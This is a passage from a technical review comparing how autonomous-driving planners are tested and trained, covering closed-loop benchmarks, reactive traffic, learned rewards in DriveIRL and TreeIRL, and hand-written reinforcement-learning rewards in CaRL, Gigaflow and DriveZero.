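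Switching from open-loop to closed-loop testing can reverse the ranking of two planners. On nuPlan, an imitation-learning planner called UrbanDriver scored 0.90 in open loop and 0.68 in closed loop with replayed traffic. A simple rule-based planner scored 0.30 and 0.73 on the same tests. nuPlan's open-loop score measures how closely a planner matches the human driver's path, which the rule-based planner was not designed to do.

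NAVSIM's score follows closed-loop results better than path distances do, but the two still differ. In *LaWanle* (November 2026), Gao, Gao and colleagues tested leading driving models on 269 turns in simulators built from real recordings. Four models that succeeded on 86 to 95% of turns in NAVSIM passed only 9 to 68% in closed loop, even though the closed-loop pass criterion was more lenient. Replays of the human drives passed 88 to 100%.

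The researchers then moved the cars slightly at the entrance to the junction. On turns that the models otherwise passed, a 5-centimetre sideways shift caused only one failure in 176 runs, so the models could evidently recover from a single small offset. When they instead rotated the car 4 degrees towards its weaker side, three models failed 3 of 17, 5 of 27 and 14 of 44 turns. Over ten metres, an uncorrected 4-degree error moves a car 0.7 metres sideways. Rotating each plan to cancel the car's heading error fixed 36 of 71 failed turns, while rotations of the same size in random directions fixed three.

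### Traffic that cannot brake

In log replay, other road users repeat their recorded motion whatever the tested car does. Suppose the recorded driver travelled at 10 metres per second with another car 15 metres behind at the same speed. If the tested car slows to 6 metres per second, the replayed car closes the gap at 4 metres per second and hits it after 3.75 seconds, whereas the real driver behind would have braked.

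Penalizing the tested car for being hit from behind would make a cautious policy look dangerous, so nuPlan and NAVSIM do not count these collisions against it. As a result, a car that brakes sharply for no reason may lose points for comfort and progress, but not for the crash it causes. Waymax counts any overlap between two vehicles as a collision, whoever was at fault, so its collision rates are not comparable with nuPlan's.

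Reactive traffic avoids the false collision. Both nuPlan and Waymax can control other vehicles with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a vehicle's acceleration from its speed and its gap to the vehicle ahead. In nuPlan, pedestrians and cyclists still repeat their recordings. IDM drivers are also unusually obliging. In *Waymax*, the researchers trained policies by reinforcement learning on a hand-written reward that penalised only collisions and leaving the road, then measured how many drives included a collision:

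| Traffic during training | Tested in replayed traffic | Tested in IDM traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed | 8.7% | 4.9% |
| IDM | 25.2% | 6.5% |

The policy trained in IDM traffic collided almost four times as often in replayed traffic, where the other cars did not make way for it. The researchers think it had learned to rely on other cars to brake. Some of these collisions would not happen on a real road, but the policy trained on replay drove among the same unresponsive cars and collided much less. Methods that train a reward and policy together, such as adversarial IRL, could produce the same reliance, since they also train the policy in a simulator.

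IDM traffic can also distort a test. Karnchanachari and colleagues warn that it may favour their rule-based planner, which uses a similar model. *DriveZero* (2026) describes training a policy in traffic controlled by that same policy, to make encounters more natural. This helped little on nuPlan, and DriveZero's developers at Xiaomi suggest that IDM traffic does not reward natural interaction. *nuPlan-R* (2025) adds reactive multi-agent traffic to nuPlan. Because a good average can hide a serious weakness, it also reports how many drives avoid a score of zero and how many score above 0.5 on every core measure.

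### Rewarding the plan or the drive

When a score is used as a training reward, the policy neglects what the score fails to measure. Zhu, Qu and colleagues showed this in *Beyond the Benchmark* (November 2026) while adapting a published driving model to a new vehicle. They recorded a person driving 13.2 kilometres through a city centre for 51 minutes and trained the model to imitate the recordings. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning, where the reward was a hand-written score based on NAVSIM's second version with extra traffic rules.

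The trajectory reward applied this score to the whole path that the driving model planned. The execution reward applied it to the motion that resulted when the car repeatedly followed the start of a plan and then planned again. For the final test, a video-generating model produced the front camera's view as the car moved, and other road users repeated their recorded motion. The test had 90 events of four seconds each, and the driving model made a new plan every 0.53 seconds.

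| Training | Open-loop score | Closed-loop success | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published model | 0.698 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | 0.784 | 84.4% | 7.8% |
| Imitation, then trajectory reward | 0.809 | 78.1% | 12.2% |
| Imitation, then execution reward | 0.763 | 94.4% | 2.6% |
| The same, with a human speed range | 0.785 | 95.2% | 1.9% |

Training on the trajectory reward produced the best open-loop score but the worst closed-loop driving. Zhu and colleagues traced this to speed. They gave each model the same camera images with different input speeds and measured how much its planned speed in the first segment exceeded the input speed. The difference was 0.18 metres per second for the published model, 0.64 after imitation and 0.70 after training on the trajectory reward.

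The trajectory score barely changes with such an error. Making the first segment of human trajectories 1 metre per second faster, with later speeds unchanged, changed the average score by less than 0.001. But the car executes only the first segment before it plans again. An extra 0.70 metres per second at each of seven replans would add 4.9 metres per second (about 18 km/h) if nothing else slowed the car. The execution reward reflects this build-up.

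The last row of the table adds a bonus for keeping the first change of speed within a range observed in human driving. The advantage over the execution reward alone is about two drives out of 270 (90 events for each of three training runs), so most of the benefit came from scoring the executed motion. The researchers also trained without generated video, keeping the recorded camera images and updating only the car's own state, such as its speed. This cut the time for one practice drive from 17 seconds to 0.9.

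The published model had failed in open loop on half of the 90 events, which may exaggerate the improvement over it. The comparison between the two rewards is fairer because both started from the same imitation-trained model. However, the harm from the trajectory reward did not recur when the researchers repeated the training on NAVSIM data. On 180 NAVSIM events, success was 88.3% after imitation, 89.6% with the trajectory reward and 90.9% with the execution reward and human speed range. The adapted planner was trained on data from a real vehicle but drove only in simulation.

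IRL methods that score whole candidate trajectories may have the same weakness. Two candidates that differ only slightly at the start may have almost identical features over the full horizon, but the car will repeat that small difference at every replan. Researchers could check for this by recomputing the features on the executed path and comparing them with those of the demonstrations.

### Is the reward right, or only the policy?

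A closed-loop score measures how well a policy drives in one simulator, but it can't show whether the learned reward describes what the expert wanted. In Bonsu's CARLA experiment, the car stopped at red lights and crossed on green under a reward that gave it points for *seeing* a red light. A policy can also score badly with a good reward if the planner is weak or the reinforcement learning fails.

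Retraining tests the reward more directly. The idea is to keep the reward, discard the policy and change something about the world:

1. Learn the reward from demonstrations and fix it.
2. Change the town, the traffic rule or the vehicle's dynamics, preferably one at a time.
3. Train a new policy from scratch on the fixed reward, or let a planner solve the new problem.
4. Compare it with the old policy moved over unchanged, and with a policy trained in the new setting on a reward known to be correct.

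The last comparison guards against blaming the reward for a failure of training. Where a true reward is available, the share of the possible improvement that the learned reward delivers is

$$\frac{V_{\text{retrained}}-V_{\text{old}}}{V_{\text{best}}-V_{\text{old}}},$$

where each V is the true reward that a policy collects in the new setting. For human driving there is no true reward, so researchers would have to use collisions, completed routes and similar measures instead.

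Testing in a new town shows whether the reward has memorised particular roads, as the largest Google Maps model was designed to do. Changing the dynamics shows whether it rewards the expert's actions instead of their results. Suppose experts approach a stop line at 15 metres per second and brake at 6 metres per second squared, stopping in about 19 metres. A reward for starting to brake 20 metres before the line works on a dry road. If a wet road halves the braking, the car needs 37.5 metres and stops 17.5 metres past the line. With a reward for being stationary at the line, a policy retrained on the wet road would brake earlier.

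A new traffic rule is a fair test only if the reward takes the rule as an input. For example, a reward learned only from driving in France cannot account for the British rule of keeping left. The natural test for a context hierarchy is to withhold one combination of contexts, train on the others, and test on the withheld one. The CHIRL study does not include this test.

Fu, Luo and Levine came closest to the full procedure when they disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. If GAIL's unchanged policy is treated as the old policy, their learned reward delivered 51% of the possible improvement. Gui, Doshi and Banerjee also changed the dynamics and goals of simulated robots, but their learner saw a few expert states from each new combination of dynamics and goals. In Finn, Levine and Abbeel's pouring task, only the policy trained alongside the reward did well, which shows why the old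 policy must be discarded.

For driving, the nearest examples are the new contexts that Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues used and the unfamiliar town in the CARLA study with labelled maps. In both, a planner did well with the learned reward in a new setting, but neither experiment changed how the car responded to the controls. That change is easiest to make in a simulator, though a simulator cannot settle how a reward will work in the real world. *Waymax* calls the gap between simulation and reality an important limitation, and TreeIRL's results differed between simulation and real driving.

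nuPlan already contains the recordings for a test of traffic rules, because Singapore drives on the left and the three American cities on the right. Karnchanachari and colleagues trained UrbanDriver only on Las Vegas. In reactive traffic it scored 0.57 there, 0.50 in Boston, 0.32 in Pittsburgh and 0.18 in Singapore. The drop in Pittsburgh shows that the side of the road is only part of the difficulty, so a retraining test would need an unfamiliar right-hand city as a control.

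## How have learned rewards performed in a real car?

On a public road, other drivers react to the car, and its sensors, brakes and computing delays are real. Researchers can't compare planners there by counting collisions, because a safety driver takes over before one happens. They usually count takeovers instead, but these depend on the driver's judgement as well as the planner.

### Tuning the reward in Baidu's planner

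An early road test came from Baidu, the Chinese technology company. Fan, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *An Auto-tuning Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, used IRL to tune the part of its Apollo planner that chooses a speed along a given path. For each recorded moment, they sampled random trajectories from the same starting point and trained a small neural network to rate the human's trajectory above them:

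$$\text{Loss}=\sum_i L\big(V(\tau_{\text{human}})-V(\tau_i)\big),\qquad L(y)=\begin{cases}y & \text{if } y\ge 0\\ 0.05\,y & \text{if } y<0.\end{cases}$$

V acts as a cost here, since lowering the loss lowers V for the human's trajectory. A random trajectory with a lower V than the human's produces a full correction, and one with a higher V produces a twentieth of that. The method doesn't require computing a partition function.

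Comparing trajectories within one scene keeps differences between scenes out of the reward. For example, everyone drives slowly in a traffic jam, whether or not they like driving slowly. Fan and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell human from random trajectories across all scenes at once. Neither version collided in over 3,400 simulated cases, but the car's forward jerk stayed within limits 98% of the time with the scene-by-scene method and 71% with the classifier.

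Cars using the tuned reward drove more than 25,000 road miles between April and July 2018. Fan and colleagues describe the performance as good, but they give no takeover figures or comparison with a hand-tuned reward.

### DriveIRL

In *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues at Motional, a self-driving car company, give much more detail about a planner called DriveIRL. They call it the first learning-based planner to drive in dense urban traffic using IRL, and in the later version, *DriveIRL* (2023), the first *published* one. Baidu's tests came earlier, though Fan and colleagues don't say how dense the traffic was.

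In each planning cycle, DriveIRL generates candidate trajectories, removes unsafe ones and scores the rest. Each candidate follows the route at a constant acceleration, ranging from braking at 5 m/s² to speeding up at 1.5 m/s², and returns smoothly to the lane centre. The generator usually produces 50 to 150 candidates.

The safety filter then checks whether the car could still stop if it followed a candidate for one second and braked after that. It assumes that the car brakes at 2.5 m/s², with a limit on jerk, and that all other vehicles immediately brake at 3.5 m/s². The filter removes the candidate if the distance to the vehicle ahead would ever fall below 1.5 metres. Because the car makes a new plan well within a second, it should always have a safe way to stop.

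Suppose the car and the vehicle ahead both travel at 10 m/s. The vehicle ahead would stop within 14.3 metres. A candidate that holds its speed takes the car 10 metres in the first second and another 23.5 metres while braking, so it passes only if the gap is at least

$$10+23.5-14.3+1.5=20.7\text{ metres}.$$

A candidate that brakes at 2.5 m/s² from the start needs a gap of only 7.2 metres. At a gap of 15 metres, the filter would therefore force the car to slow down.

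The guarantee may not hold if another car brakes harder than the filter assumes or cuts in at less than the required gap. DriveIRL's own candidates include braking at 5 m/s², which is harder than the filter assumes for other cars. The filter also requires a larger gap than some people keep. At 10 m/s it requires 20.7 metres, or just over two seconds, while the expert drivers came within 1.7 seconds of the vehicle ahead in 6% of the recordings.

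### How DriveIRL learns its scores

The scoring network receives six groups of features:

- time to collision, checked at six points along the trajectory
- the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead
- the highest jerk
- the highest sideways acceleration
- how the trajectory continues the car's last second of motion
- speed relative to the limit

The network gives each group a score y<sub>i</sub> between −1 and 1, using information from the other groups. The reward is the sum of these scores multiplied by learned weights, r(τ) = Σ w<sub>i</sub>y<sub>i</sub>. The network has about 88,700 parameters, compared with several million in the Volkswagen networks.

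Training uses maximum-entropy IRL over the candidates. The target τ* is the candidate closest to what the human did. If the model gives it a probability of P(τ*), the loss for that recording is

$$\ell=-\big(1-P(\tau^*)\big)^2\log P(\tau^*).$$

Most of the recordings are easy, so the squared factor, known as focal loss, helps by making training concentrate on those the model gets wrong. A target with a probability of 0.1 contributes 22 times as much loss as one with a probability of 0.9 without the factor, and about 1,800 times as much with it.

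The dataset has 182,032 recordings from Las Vegas, each 11 seconds long, totaling about 556 hours. Phan-Minh and colleagues used three fifths of the recordings for training. The car never moved in 29% of them. The team removed recordings with lane changes because they mainly wanted DriveIRL to learn to follow traffic.

They then changed one part of the method at a time and measured the effect in 1,000 closed-loop simulations with replayed traffic:

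| Version | Collided with a vehicle ahead | Came within 1.5 m of it |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Without time to collision | 5.5% | 7.0% |
| Without distance and speed of the vehicle ahead | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| Possibly unsafe candidates allowed as targets | 3.6% | 4.9% |
| Human's recorded path as target | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| No random errors in the starting position during training | 0.5% | 5.5% |

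Removing time to collision raised the collision rate from 0.001 to 0.055. The network did not learn an equally good substitute from distances and speeds, even with hundreds of hours of driving data.

Allowing unsafe targets raised the rate to 0.036. Although the human drivers did not crash, the candidate path closest to a human's may hit something, and the network then learns to prefer it. Using the recorded human path as the target avoids this problem, but it cut the comfort score from 0.84 to 0.55. Phan-Minh and colleagues point out that recorded paths differ systematically from the generator's, and that no recorded path is available when the car is driving.

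The candidates covered normal driving well. Over six seconds, the closest one averaged 0.31 metres from the human's path, including a penalty for heading errors, while the one DriveIRL chose averaged 1.22 metres. Most of DriveIRL's error therefore came from the scoring.

Using the filter while driving also cut collisions from 0.3% to 0.1% on 3,000 test scenes, but slightly reduced comfort and progress.

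### A short drive on the Las Vegas Strip

Motional then tested DriveIRL on the Las Vegas Strip, where it met heavy traffic, abrupt braking and cars cutting in. Without the filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 miles of an 11-mile route, and the safety driver took over twice because of how it drove. With the filter, it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, with no such takeovers. The safety driver drove the remaining miles, in places where they had to take control anyway, such as construction zones and bus stops.

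These drives showed that the system could work in real traffic, but they were too short to measure its safety. Even if the filter had made no difference, the car would have had about a one in five chance of driving 6.9 miles without a takeover.

### TreeIRL

DriveIRL generates much the same range of accelerations in every situation, so most of its candidates brake or speed up too much, and the filter sometimes removes every suitable one. In *TreeIRL*, Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025), also at Motional, therefore replaced the generator with Monte Carlo tree search, which was also used in the Go program AlphaGo.

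The search controls only the car's speed along the centre of its lane. Every half second it can choose one of five values of jerk, from −2 to 2 m/s³. Over eight seconds this allows 5<sup>16</sup>, or about 150 billion, sequences, so the program builds a tree of the promising ones in 400 rounds:

1. It starts from the present and follows the tree, choosing at each state the action with the highest value of

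$$Q(s,a)+\frac{1}{5}\sqrt{\frac{\sum_b N(s,b)+1}{N(s,a)+1}} .$$

2. When it reaches an action it has not tried, it estimates the rest of the reward by letting the Intelligent Driver Model finish the eight seconds.
3. It uses the result to update the averages for every action on the way.

Q is the average reward that an action has led to so far, and N is how often the search has tried it. The square root is large for actions the search has rarely tried, so it keeps exploring them. At the end, the program follows the most visited branches first and collects 100 trajectories, which takes about 10 milliseconds. Tomov and colleagues also tried guiding the search with a policy trained by reinforcement learning, but some versions took more than half a second, which is too slow because the car needs a new plan at least every tenth of a second.

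The reward inside the search is hand-written. It penalises jerk, acceleration, departures from the speed limit, stopping too far back, small gaps and collisions. Hitting the vehicle ahead with a speed difference of 5 m/s loses 250 points. Braking at 5 m/s² loses 5 points per half second, or 80 over the full eight seconds, so the search will select braking if it predicts the collision. The search uses a single prediction of how other vehicles will move, in which they do not react to the car.

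A learned scorer then picks the most human-like of the 100 trajectories. Tomov and colleagues trained it on 1,360 hours of expert driving, much as for DriveIRL, but when choosing the target they gave early points on the trajectory more weight than later ones, and gave matching the human's speed five times as much weight as before. These changes make small early errors less likely to be missed in training, and avoid penalising the model for not predicting events such as a traffic light turning green.

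### Simulated and road results

Tomov and colleagues compared TreeIRL with the search alone and with a newer version of DriveIRL, with and without its filter. They had ruled out three other planners, including Gigaflow, after the nuPlan tests.

| Test | Search alone | DriveIRL | DriveIRL with filter | TreeIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions, 7,051 nuPlan scenes | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
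| At-fault collisions, 134 hard cut-ins | 31% | 34% | 16% | 19% |
| Comfort score, hard cut-ins | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Front collisions, 717 detailed simulations | 4% | 5% | 3% | 3% |
| Miles driven on the road | 115.8 | 64.3 | 87.9 | 268.4 |
| Road miles per safety takeover | 7.68 | 1.43 | 6.76 | 17.89 |

The full set of nuPlan scenes was too easy to show differences in collisions among the four planners, but the hard cut-ins, in which another car suddenly appears a short distance ahead, did show them. DriveIRL with its filter had slightly fewer collisions than TreeIRL, by about four drives, but its ride was less comfortable. The detailed simulations, which ran the car's complete software on situations that had caused trouble on the road, also showed small differences in collisions.

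The differences were much larger on the road. DriveIRL without its filter had less than twice TreeIRL's collision rate in the detailed simulations, but over 12 times TreeIRL's takeover rate in Las Vegas. One reason is that safety drivers take over when the car seems about to hit something, and a planner that brakes late will seem dangerous more often than it is. When Tomov and colleagues simulated what would have happened without the takeovers, a substantial number of cases did not end in a collision. They argue that these takeovers still matter because passengers would also feel in danger.

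The planners also used different software to turn their plans into controls. For each type of planner, Motional chose whichever of two options drove better. The one for DriveIRL was slower, and the planner and software together took 73 milliseconds on average, compared with 15 for the other type. This delay, rather than the reward, could explain some of DriveIRL's late braking.

### Is TreeIRL a hundred times safer than DriveIRL?

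Tomov and colleagues say that TreeIRL's safety on the road was about two orders of magnitude better than DriveIRL's, which means about 100 times. Dividing the miles driven by the miles per event gives the number of takeovers behind this claim:

| Reason for takeover | Search alone | DriveIRL | DriveIRL with filter | TreeIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead | 2 | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| Vehicle cutting in | 0 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
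| Traffic light | 6 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Other safety reasons | 7 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| Total | 15 | 45 | 13 | 15 |

The claim fits only the failures that occurred behind another vehicle. DriveIRL had one such failure every 2.57 miles, while TreeIRL had none in 268.4 miles, a distance 104 times as long. But because TreeIRL had no such failures, its true rate is uncertain. The data are also compatible with one failure every 90 miles, which would be a 35-fold improvement.

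The improvement was about eightfold for traffic lights and 12.5-fold for all safety takeovers together. If takeovers happen independently and at a steady rate, the 95% confidence interval for the overall figure runs from about 7 to 22, which rules out a 100-fold improvement.

Eleven of TreeIRL's 15 takeovers had causes outside the three categories that Tomov and colleagues report. DriveIRL had no takeovers of this kind, though it drove only a quarter as far. Details of those 11 cases would be more useful for understanding TreeIRL's remaining weaknesses than the categories in which it did well.

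The planners drove different distances, and traffic could have differed between drives. Tomov and colleagues also do not mention keeping the safety drivers from knowing which planner was in control. A driver who had already stopped DriveIRL from hitting several cars might intervene earlier the next time.

### What the learned reward contributed

Most of the safety improvement over DriveIRL came from parts that engineers designed. The filter alone raised the distance between takeovers from 1.43 to 6.76 miles. Tree search with a hand-written reward and no learned scorer reached 7.68 miles.

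Adding the learned scorer to the search raised this to 17.89 miles, 2.3 times as far (95% interval about 1.1 to 4.8). Some of the gain may come from smoother braking that worried the safety drivers less. But the scorer also cut collisions in the hard simulated cut-ins from 31% to 19%, where safety drivers' impressions could not affect the result. Human driving evidently carries some information about safety that the hand-written reward lacked.

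The scorer's clearest effect was on driving style. The test crew reported jerky driving every 2.83 miles with the search alone and every 13.42 miles with TreeIRL. Automatic measurements show a smaller benefit:

| Road miles per event, measured automatically | Search alone | DriveIRL | DriveIRL with filter | TreeIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly uncomfortable braking | 7.24 | 64.3 | 17.58 | 15.79 |
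| Harshly uncomfortable braking | 8.91 | 4.29 | 4.88 | 9.59 |
| Sudden brake taps | 1.08 | 0.43 | 1.03 | 1.11 |

The scorer halved the rate of mild discomfort but barely changed the other two rates. Tomov and colleagues write that the road results favour TreeIRL on all metrics, but both versions of DriveIRL did better on mild braking. The crew, however, reported about 20 mild events with DriveIRL where the automatic measure found one.

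A filter can also make a car worse to ride in. The crew complained about slow driving once every 2.84 miles with the filter, every 5.85 miles without it, and every 134 miles with TreeIRL. Tomov and colleagues suggest that too few good candidates remain after the filter removes the dangerous ones. The two-second gap that the filter requires at steady speed may also have contributed. Search avoids much of this problem because it builds its candidates around a response that already suits the situation.

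This suggests that search and filters handle most of the danger, while the learned reward chooses among acceptable options. The evidence covers only speed control within a lane, in one city. TreeIRL did not change lanes or steer around anything, so its scorer was not tested on the kind of choice CHIRL was designed for, such as which lane to turn from or which side of the road to use.

### Driverless trucks

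Aurora, an American company that operates driverless trucks, uses a similar division on a much larger scale. Bagnell (2024) explains in *AI Alignment* that Aurora's planner proposes many trajectories and ranks them several times a second. Bagnell, who co-wrote the original paper on maximum-entropy IRL, says Aurora uses that method to learn the ranking reward from expert driving.

Aurora uses hand-written rules, which it calls invariants, for rare dangers such as a vehicle coming the wrong way down a motorway. Bagnell says this is because demonstrations of these events may not exist, and expert drivers may handle them badly because they have never met one. Where recordings are missing or uninformative, Aurora also has people label simulated situations, and it can learn from which of two options they prefer.

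In a quarterly letter, Aurora reports that its trucks had passed 370,000 driverless miles by April 2026 with no collisions attributed to its system. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) puts the total at 440,000 miles by June. No attributed collisions in 370,000 miles is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about one every 120,000 miles. Even so, if the trucks still use the design Bagnell described in 2024, this is far stronger evidence that a planner of this type can work on public roads than a few hundred miles with a safety driver. But these figures cover the whole system on freight routes, and Aurora has not published a comparison that isolates the learned reward.

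Running IRL on recordings has the practical advantage that the car doesn't have to drive badly in traffic while it learns. The scorers in DriveIRL and TreeIRL both learned this way. By contrast, *From Learning to Mastery* (2025) describes a real vehicle that learned on the road by reinforcement learning, with a person ready to take over. Its driving was highly random and needed frequent takeovers for the first 10,000 steps, and it could complete its route alone only by 80,000 steps.

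## Is a learned reward better than a simple hand-written one?

Learning a reward from recordings is worthwhile only if the learned reward is better than one engineers can write by hand. Since 2025, several teams have trained strong driving policies by reinforcement learning on short hand-written rewards, using far more simulated driving than earlier work, and their scores make learning the reward harder to justify.

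### Rewarding progress along the route

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, reward a car for covering its route and cut that reward when it drives badly. The reward at each time step is

$$r_t=RC_t\prod p_t-T.$$

RC<sub>t</sub> is the percentage of the route that the car completes during the step, so a whole drive can earn at most 100 points. Each p<sub>t</sub> is a soft penalty, a factor between 0 and 1. Serious infractions, such as a collision or leaving the road, end the drive, and the car forfeits the rest of the route. T takes off 1 more point for a collision or a red light and is otherwise 0. In CARLA, the soft penalties are:

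| Behaviour | Factor |
|---|---|
| Driving on the pavement or in an oncoming lane | 0 |
| Drifting from the lane centre | Falls from 1 at the centre to 0 at the lane marking |
| Speeding | Falls from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it |
| Being within one second of a collision at current speeds | 0.5 |
| Exceeding any of six comfort limits | 1, minus one twelfth for each limit exceeded |

The last two penalties continue for 500 steps, or 50 seconds. On a 1-kilometre route at 10 metres per second, each 0.1-second step of good driving earns 0.1 points. Driving 4 km/h too fast halves this to 0.05, and a recent near miss halves it again to 0.025.

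The formula has no explicit weight for safety against time, but it implies one. Training uses a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so at 0.1 points per step the rest of a long drive is worth about 10 points. A crash loses those 10 points plus 1 more, equal to about 11 seconds of progress. If that were the only penalty, a 1% risk of crashing would be worth taking to save just over 0.1 seconds. The near-miss penalty makes the car more careful because it halves the reward for 50 seconds, which loses about 5 points even without a crash. Engineers therefore still set the trade-off through the discount factor and the length of the penalties.

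### A simple reward against a complex one

Roach, a popular earlier policy for CARLA, learned from a denser reward. It adds up separate terms for how close the car is to a desired speed, position and heading, all set by hand-written rules. This gives the learner constant guidance, but also more ways to exploit the reward. Jaeger and colleagues found that a policy trained on it sometimes learned to wait at green lights until they turned red, because standing still at a red light earns the full reward for speed. Bonsu's learned reward for seeing red lights had a similar flaw.

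To compare the two rewards, Jaeger and colleagues trained policies on each with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much the policy changes at once. They also varied the mini-batch size, which is the number of driving steps that each update averages over. The table gives driving scores on the longest6 v2 benchmark, with the standard deviation across five training runs:

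| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach's complex reward | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| Route completion with penalties | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With the larger mini-batch, the policy trained on Roach's reward stood still on many routes, which earned high rewards for position and heading. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that averaging over more steps makes training smoother and so less likely to escape such a local optimum.

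With the best mini-batch size for each reward, the scores are 38 and 34, little more than one standard error apart. The simple reward's main advantage is that it works with large mini-batches, which many simulators can fill in parallel. Jaeger and colleagues used this to increase training from 10 million steps to 300 million, or almost a year of driving, with a mini-batch of 16,384. The driving score rose from 31 to 64. Training took a week on one server with eight graphics processors (GPUs).

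Even so, a rule-based planner called PDM-Lite scored 73, though it was given details of each dangerous situation in advance, which no real perception system could supply. A policy trained to imitate PDM-Lite scored 62, so copying a good expert worked almost as well as reinforcement learning.

Jaeger and colleagues had to change the reward for nuPlan because a car that finished its route before the test ended lost no reward by crashing afterward. They awarded 60 of the 100 points for staying in the simulation without a serious infraction. After 500 million steps, the policy scored 91.3 in replayed traffic and 90.6 in reactive traffic. Both were records for a purely learned planner, but the rule-based PDM-Closed scored 92.8 and 92.1.

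A second version beat PDM-Closed, scoring 93.9 and 93.1. It trained for a billion steps on a reward that summed progress, time to collision, speeding and comfort with the same weights as nuPlan's score. Jaeger and colleagues don't recommend this reward in general. In early CARLA tests it did worse, because standing still earned points for everything except progress. In nuPlan the car starts at the recorded driver's speed, so it can't avoid driving.

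### Self-play in Gigaflow

The simulated traffic matters as well as the reward, because a policy can learn bad habits from both replayed cars and simple reactive ones. Tomov and colleagues describe how Gigaflow (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) addresses this through self-play. The policy being trained also drives the surrounding traffic, so the other drivers improve as it does.

Gigaflow's reward is a hand-written mixture of several terms. According to Jaeger and colleagues, training randomly varies the terms' weights and gives them to the policy as input, so a single network learns many ways of driving. This resembles the contextual rewards described earlier, with the weights as the context. After training, engineers look for weights that make the policy drive well. IRL could in principle be used to choose them instead, by finding the weights under which the policy best matches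 recorded drivers.

Gigaflow scored 93.8 on nuPlan in reactive traffic. It needed about a trillion samples, a thousand times as many as the best version of CaRL, although that figure counts every simulated vehicle separately. Jaeger and colleagues consider the total computation similar to CaRL's because Gigaflow's simulator is so fast.

### DriveZero's reward and scores

The strongest nuPlan results here come from *DriveZero*, the Xiaomi system from September 2026. Its driving policy, DriveRL, learned by PPO from random initial settings. The developers used 922,703 recorded nuPlan scenes as starting points, with half the simulated traffic replayed and half controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model. Training took about 21 hours on 96 GPUs and covered roughly 52 billion steps, or 330 years of driving. The reward is

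$$r_t=h_t+(1-d_t)\Big(g_t+\frac{1}{110}\prod_{k=1}^{6}q_{t,k}\Big).$$

The term h<sub>t</sub> is −1 for a collision. For leaving the road, it starts at −2 and becomes more negative at higher speed. If such an event ends the drive, d<sub>t</sub> is 1 and the car receives no other reward for that step. The term g<sub>t</sub> gives a one-time reward of 0.5 when the car first comes within 1.5 metres of its goal. The six scores q range from 0 to 1 and cover crossing lane lines, keeping to the centreline, distance from the kerb, comfort, time to collision and speeding. Because the reward multiplies these scores, a high comfort score can't make up for a near miss.

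A simulated drive has 110 steps, so perfect scores at every step add up to 1 point. In principle, a car could earn that point by standing still safely in its lane. The only direct reward for progress is the 0.5 for reaching the goal. During training, the goal is a place the recorded driver later reached, sometimes shifted to a nearby lane centre. The policy therefore relies on human driving for its training goals, even though it never copies a human trajectory.

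| nuPlan test set | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic | Human drive replayed, in the same two settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Val14 | 95.2 | 94.3 | 93.5 / 80.3 |
| Test14-hard | 90.0 | 89.2 | 86.0 / 68.8 |
| Test14-random | 94.5 | 95.0 | 94.0 / 75.9 |

DriveRL averages 93.0 over the six tests. The average rises to 93.6 when DriveRL simulates up to 64 possible actions for one second before choosing.

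The replayed drives are a weak stand-in for human drivers, which weakens the developers' conclusion that DriveRL surpasses the human demonstrations. In reactive traffic, the replayed human cannot respond when other cars behave differently from the recording. In replayed traffic, the human loses some points because nuPlan's controller follows the recorded path imperfectly. Jaeger and colleagues found that the human drives score 96.4 on Val14 if the simulated car follows them exactly, compared with 95.2 for DriveRL and 95.5 for DriveRL with the extra search.

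The reward also omits red lights, which nuPlan does not score. In a smaller experiment, the developers added a red-light term. The policy then ran red lights in 2.03% of the scenes where the human had obeyed them, down from 3.88%. But all six nuPlan scores fell, by 1.2 to 3.1 points, so a team that chose its reward by nuPlan score would have left the term out.

DriveRL needs the exact positions of everything around it, so the developers also trained a camera-based planner to copy its trajectories. With everything else unchanged, the planner scored 93.9 on NAVSIM when it copied human trajectories and 93.6 when it copied DriveRL's. DriveRL could also generate trajectories to destinations the human had not chosen, and adding these raised the score to 94.4. The developers have since used a version of DriveRL trained by self-play to drive a small fleet in real traffic, but they do not report a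 takeover rate.

### What a short reward leaves out

TreeIRL, which picks trajectories with a scorer learned from human driving, scored 0.98 for comfort in the nuPlan tests by Tomov and colleagues, compared with 0.38 for Gigaflow. This suggests that learning improves comfort, but the evidence is not clear because the tests used Motional's own copy of Gigaflow, and the original might have done better.

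The gap also doesn't show that hand-written rewards lead to uncomfortable driving. Jaeger and colleagues included nuPlan's comfort limits in their rewards for that simulator, and their policies met them in 89% of replayed-traffic tests with the first reward and 97% with the second. DriveRL reached 99%. These figures come from different scenes than Motional's, but they suggest that a policy can learn to drive comfortably if its reward includes comfort.

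The limits come from recordings of human drivers. Jaeger and colleagues had no such recordings for CARLA's simulated vehicles, so they set wide limits that allow braking at 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration of gravity. They warn that the result might be uncomfortable in a real car. Human data was therefore useful even for a hand-written reward, although a few thresholds were enough to convey it.

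Courtesy is harder to reduce to a threshold. Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second moves into the left lane, 15 metres ahead of a car doing 20. At those speeds they would collide in 1.5 seconds, but CaRL's penalty covers only the next second. If the other driver immediately brakes at 4 m/s², the time to collision never falls below one second, so the first car keeps its full reward for progress. It could also keep a full nuPlan score.

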